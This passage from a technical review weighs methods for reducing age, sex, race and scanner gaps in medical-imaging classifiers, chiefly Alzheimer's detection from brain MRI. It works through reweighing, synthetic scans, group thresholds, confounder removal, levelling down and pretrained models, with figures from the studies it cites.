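| Features from the affected region | Irrelevant differences elsewhere in the scan | Can miss unusual forms of the disease |
| Larger pretrained models | Features learned from too few scans | Inherit the imbalances of the pretraining scans |

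### Balancing the training data

Balancing the training set stops a network from learning to guess the diagnosis from a patient's sex or race. When Achara and colleagues linked sex to diagnosis in the training data, their networks became less accurate. The effect was weaker for race, probably because ADNI had too few Black participants to build a strongly skewed set.

The simplest way to balance is to discard people from the larger groups. Klingenberg and colleagues lost a quarter of their participants this way, going from 573 to 432. Another way, reweighing, keeps everybody but changes how much each person counts in training:

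weight = P(group) × P(diagnosis) / P(group and diagnosis)

With reweighing, in the ADNI sample where 39% of men and 30% of women had Alzheimer's disease, a woman with the disease would count as 1.15 people and a man with it as 0.88, assuming equal numbers of men and women. After weighting, 34.5% of each sex would have the disease. Reweighing is riskier when a combination of group and diagnosis is rare, because a few people then carry large weights and the network can memorise them.

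Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest CT scans and scored them in ten groups by age and sex. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Discarding data to create a balanced training set raised the worst group's score from 0.172 to 0.204 but lowered the average from 0.784 to 0.728.

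Training first on 40,000 synthetic scans, spread evenly across the groups, and then on only 1% of the real training scans gave much better results. The average score rose to 0.83 and the worst group's to 0.52. However, the program that made the synthetic scans was trained on 62,829 real ones, more than the whole training set the synthetic scans were supposed to replace. Those real scans also appear to include the ones used to test the classifiers, which would inflate the scores.

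Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FairGen*, tested synthetic images for dementia classification, using 1,234 brain-MRI slices from 150 people. With the real images alone, the sensitivity gap between people under 75 and older people was 1.68. Adding FairGen's images reduced it to 0.66, while adding images from a generator trained with ordinary balanced sampling increased it to 2.28.

The evidence that synthetic scans reduce gaps on brain MRI is weak. If the reported figures are percentage points, the improvement is about one point, and with 150 people in all, a single patient changes an age group's result by more than that. In six of the seven methods compared on brain MRI, the demographic-parity gap is also exactly 1.00 larger than the sensitivity gap, which is unlikely if the two were measured separately. In a blinded comparison, experts preferred the synthetic brain image to a real one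 in only 25% of pairs, against 55% for chest X-rays and 85% for skin images.

Balancing the training data cannot remove a gap that has another cause. Klingenberg and colleagues still found a sex gap after balancing. Similarly, *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2023), which covers software that builds an image from incomplete scanner data, reports that rebalancing the training set showed imbalance was not a major cause of the differences by age and sex.

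### Separate models and extra weight for one group

A separate model for men could learn a male pattern of atrophy, but from only about half the scans. A4-MR's single-sex probes did worse than the probe trained on everyone, even on the sex they were trained on. A smaller training set can lower performance considerably. When D'souza and colleagues trained the Alzheimer's probe on a tenth of the usual data, roughly 70 people, its AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.757.

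One compromise is to train a shared model first and then specialise it. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) describes a version in which a network trains briefly on everyone, and copies of it then continue training on one group each. The copies keep the general features, but each still finishes training on a small sample.

A more flexible method trains one model on everybody but gives extra weight to the group that matters. Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, minimised this quantity:

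loss = (1 − α) × average error in the source group + α × average error in the target group

Suppose the source group has 1,600 people and the target group, the one the model has to serve, has 40. α is the target group's share of the total weight in training. With α = 0.024, everyone counts equally, as in ordinary training. With α = 0.1, each target person counts about 4.4 times as much as each source person. The researchers chose α by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data.

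One study's Alzheimer's data covered 2,095 people in five collections. For each pairing of groups, the study trained an ensemble on the source group plus 10% of the target group. This improved the AUC for several target groups, including men and people under 65. A model trained on people aged 70 to 75 and adapted to those aged 65 to 70 had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.924 for a model trained on the 65-to-70 group alone.

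Adaptation also helped the Alzheimer's models with a harder task, predicting which people with MCI would progress within three years. For people under 65, it raised the AUC of a model trained on over-80s from 0.734 to 0.804.

The method produced no significant gain for some groups, and results for women sometimes got slightly worse. The AUC for people over 80 stayed below that of other age groups even when the model was trained directly on that group. Wang, Erus and colleagues suggest that the strong effects of normal ageing make the two diagnoses harder to separate at that age. If so, more scans would not fully close the gap.

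Very small groups are also a problem. Only about 28 of the 2,095 people were Asian, so 10% of the Asian group is about three people. A neural network trained only on the Asian participants had an AUC of 0.365 in White participants, which is worse than guessing.

The high AUCs don't come from MRI alone, because the models also used cognitive scores, including the MMSE, which itself helps to decide the diagnosis. Adaptation also requires the original training data. A hospital that buys a model normally has only the model, so the developer would have to adapt it.

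### Thresholds for each age and scanner

If ageing or a change of scanner only shifts a model's scores, a separate threshold for each group corrects the errors, as in the worked example on age. In the A4-MR results, lowering the threshold for people under 70 by 0.8 standard deviations would find about 26 more of every 100 younger patients, but would wrongly flag up to 17 more of every 100 healthy younger people. These figures assume that the distribution of scores has the same shape in both age groups.

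Setting the thresholds requires local data. With 50 healthy people, an estimate of 90% specificity has a margin of error of about 8 points. Three age bands and two field strengths make six groups, so even this rough precision requires 300 healthy people, and some hospitals have far fewer. Fitting one smooth correction for age and one constant for each scanner requires less data. It also prevents a patient's result from changing suddenly when they enter a new age band. Changes in disease prevalence require a separate correction to the predicted probabilities.

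Researchers can also correct brain measurements for age before giving them to a classifier. They estimate how much each volume changes per year of age, then subtract the change expected at each person's age. The estimate should come from healthy people only, because if patients are older on average, fitting a line to everyone attributes some of their atrophy to ageing, and the correction then removes part of the disease signal.

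*Julearn* (2023) repeats an earlier test of this approach with 498 ADNI participants. Misclassified healthy people differed significantly in age from misclassified patients without the correction, but not with it. Finding no significant difference among so few misclassified people is weak evidence that the groups were equal in age, but the change is in the direction expected from the shift in scores.

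Correcting for age need not reduce accuracy. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) describes an Alzheimer's classifier that models the effect of age explicitly. It was 88.1% accurate, compared with 87.4% when the researchers left age out. The map of disease effects changed far more. It highlighted the hippocampus when the model included age but otherwise mostly showed the effects of ageing.

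Different thresholds cannot help when a model ranks one group less accurately, as the network in the 2023 sex study did with men.

### Training a model to ignore age or sex

Another approach tries to remove information about age or sex from what the network learns. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* uses a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's group. Training changes the shared layers until the second output can no longer identify the group, while the first still has to predict the disease.

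Age and disease affect some of the same anatomy, so removing information about age can also remove signs of disease. Wang, Erus and colleagues argue that a summary of a scan can only lose information, and that a summary containing nothing about age must also lose any atrophy that goes along with age. Avci and colleagues make the same point about sex.

Differences in prevalence make the loss worse. Suppose scores average 0 in healthy people and 2 in patients at every age, and that 10% of younger and 40% of older people are ill. The average score is then 0.2 in the younger group and 0.8 in the older one. A model that hides age must at least make those averages equal, for example by lowering every older person's score by 0.6. With a threshold of 1.5, its sensitivity would then be 69% in younger patients and 46% in older ones, instead of 69% in both. Hiding age separately among patients and among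 healthy people avoids this problem.

*AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (2023) shows how much correcting for confounders can remove from a model. The model's brain features originally had a correlation of −0.73 with the square of age. Removing the effects of age, sex and education cut this to about −0.04, but also sharply reduced the features' correlation with general cognitive ability. Because cognition declines with age, some of that second reduction reflects the successful removal of ageing effects rather than a loss of useful signal. The two are hard to tell apart in dementia.

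A newer method keeps the information about age but stores it separately. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each scan's features into three lists of 64 numbers. The first list predicts the diagnosis. The second must be similar for people of similar age or the same sex. The third holds whatever else varies between individuals. A decoder must rebuild the input from all three lists, which discourages the network from discarding information.

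Zhang and colleagues report higher overall accuracy than competing methods on all seven of their datasets, but this does not show that errors are more evenly spread across groups. None of the three terms in their training objective penalises age information in the diagnostic list, so the list can still contain it.

*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark covering many kinds of medical image, found no method built specifically for fairness that significantly outperformed ordinary training, either on familiar data or on data from new sources. In the 2023 Alzheimer's study, eight methods for adapting models to new groups also did not significantly outperform ordinary training.

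*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies in the software that reconstructs images, using 501 MRI exams of people with glioma and a large set of chest X-rays. One remedy trained the software on images from every combination of age and sex equally often, and the other penalised differences between groups in the error rates of the diagnostic model that read the images. Both had little effect. These results are limited evidence against the remedies, because reconstruction had not significantly changed the gaps on MRI, and the researchers deliberately left the diagnostic models unchanged, although those models already had gaps on the original images. When outlining gliomas, for example, the error (1 minus Dice) was 22% larger in the worse-served age group than in the better-served one.

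### Closing a gap by making one group worse

A developer can always close a gap between groups by making the model worse, which is called levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses. If coin tosses replaced the predictions for half the scans in the network that Klingenberg and colleagues trained, the gap in balanced accuracy between women and men would shrink from 8.5 points to about 4, but balanced accuracy would fall from 87.6% to 68.8% in women and from 79.1% to 64.6% in men.

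In the schizophrenia results of Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos, the sex gap probably narrowed partly because the classifier became less accurate for men. The baseline network was more accurate in men, who made up 63% of the sample. Careful training nearly eliminated the gap, but the overall AUC fell from 0.806 to 0.762. Unless the pooled figure is misleading, the AUC for men fell from above 0.806 to about 0.76, a loss of at least four points. The ensemble had no significant sex gap and an AUC of 0.811.

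Each group's results before and after a remedy can distinguish these outcomes, but the change in the gap alone cannot. They would also reveal a remedy that slightly improves results for the worst-served group while making them much worse for everyone else.

Levelling down may be defensible if a small loss of accuracy in the better-served group prevents many missed diagnoses in another. But patients in the better-served group gain nothing from less accurate software, and a hospital that can use different thresholds or models for different groups rarely needs to impose that loss.

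### Features from the affected region

A classifier that reads the whole scan can pick up differences between people or scanners that are unrelated to the disease. Restricting it to the affected region removes many of them. For Alzheimer's disease, D'souza and colleagues got an AUC of 0.881 using boxes around the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, compared with 0.805 using a summary of the whole image. With a tenth of the training data, the summary's AUC was 0.658, about 0.10 below that of the boxes.

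Taking features from the relevant brain structures, such as the hippocampus, matters more than removing the rest of the scan. Cropping the scan to these structures and rerunning the model gave an AUC of 0.854. Boxes around the structures therefore work better when the model processes the whole head first, perhaps because it can then compare the hippocampus with its surroundings.

The strongest evidence that focusing on one region reduces gaps comes from prostate scans, where it almost eliminated the difference between scanner makes. On brain scans, the box features still produced the large age shift at a shared threshold. The method may also fail patients whose disease spares the hippocampus, and it would be a poor choice for other dementias that begin elsewhere.

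### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining lets a model learn general features from many thousands of scans before it is trained on diagnoses, so it can learn more from the few labelled scans available for a small group. This can narrow gaps by raising accuracy in the weaker groups. A4-MR was the most accurate of the models compared on ADNI in every subgroup, so its gaps were small without any group losing accuracy. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* also reports broadly consistent AUCs by race for Neuro-JEPA.

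Pretraining does not always close these gaps, however. BrainIAC still performs unevenly by sex, and MRI-CORE by age. Developers choose the pretraining scans, and the model can perform better on whichever scanners or patients dominate them. Even a hospital using A4-MR would need to set thresholds by age and scanner.
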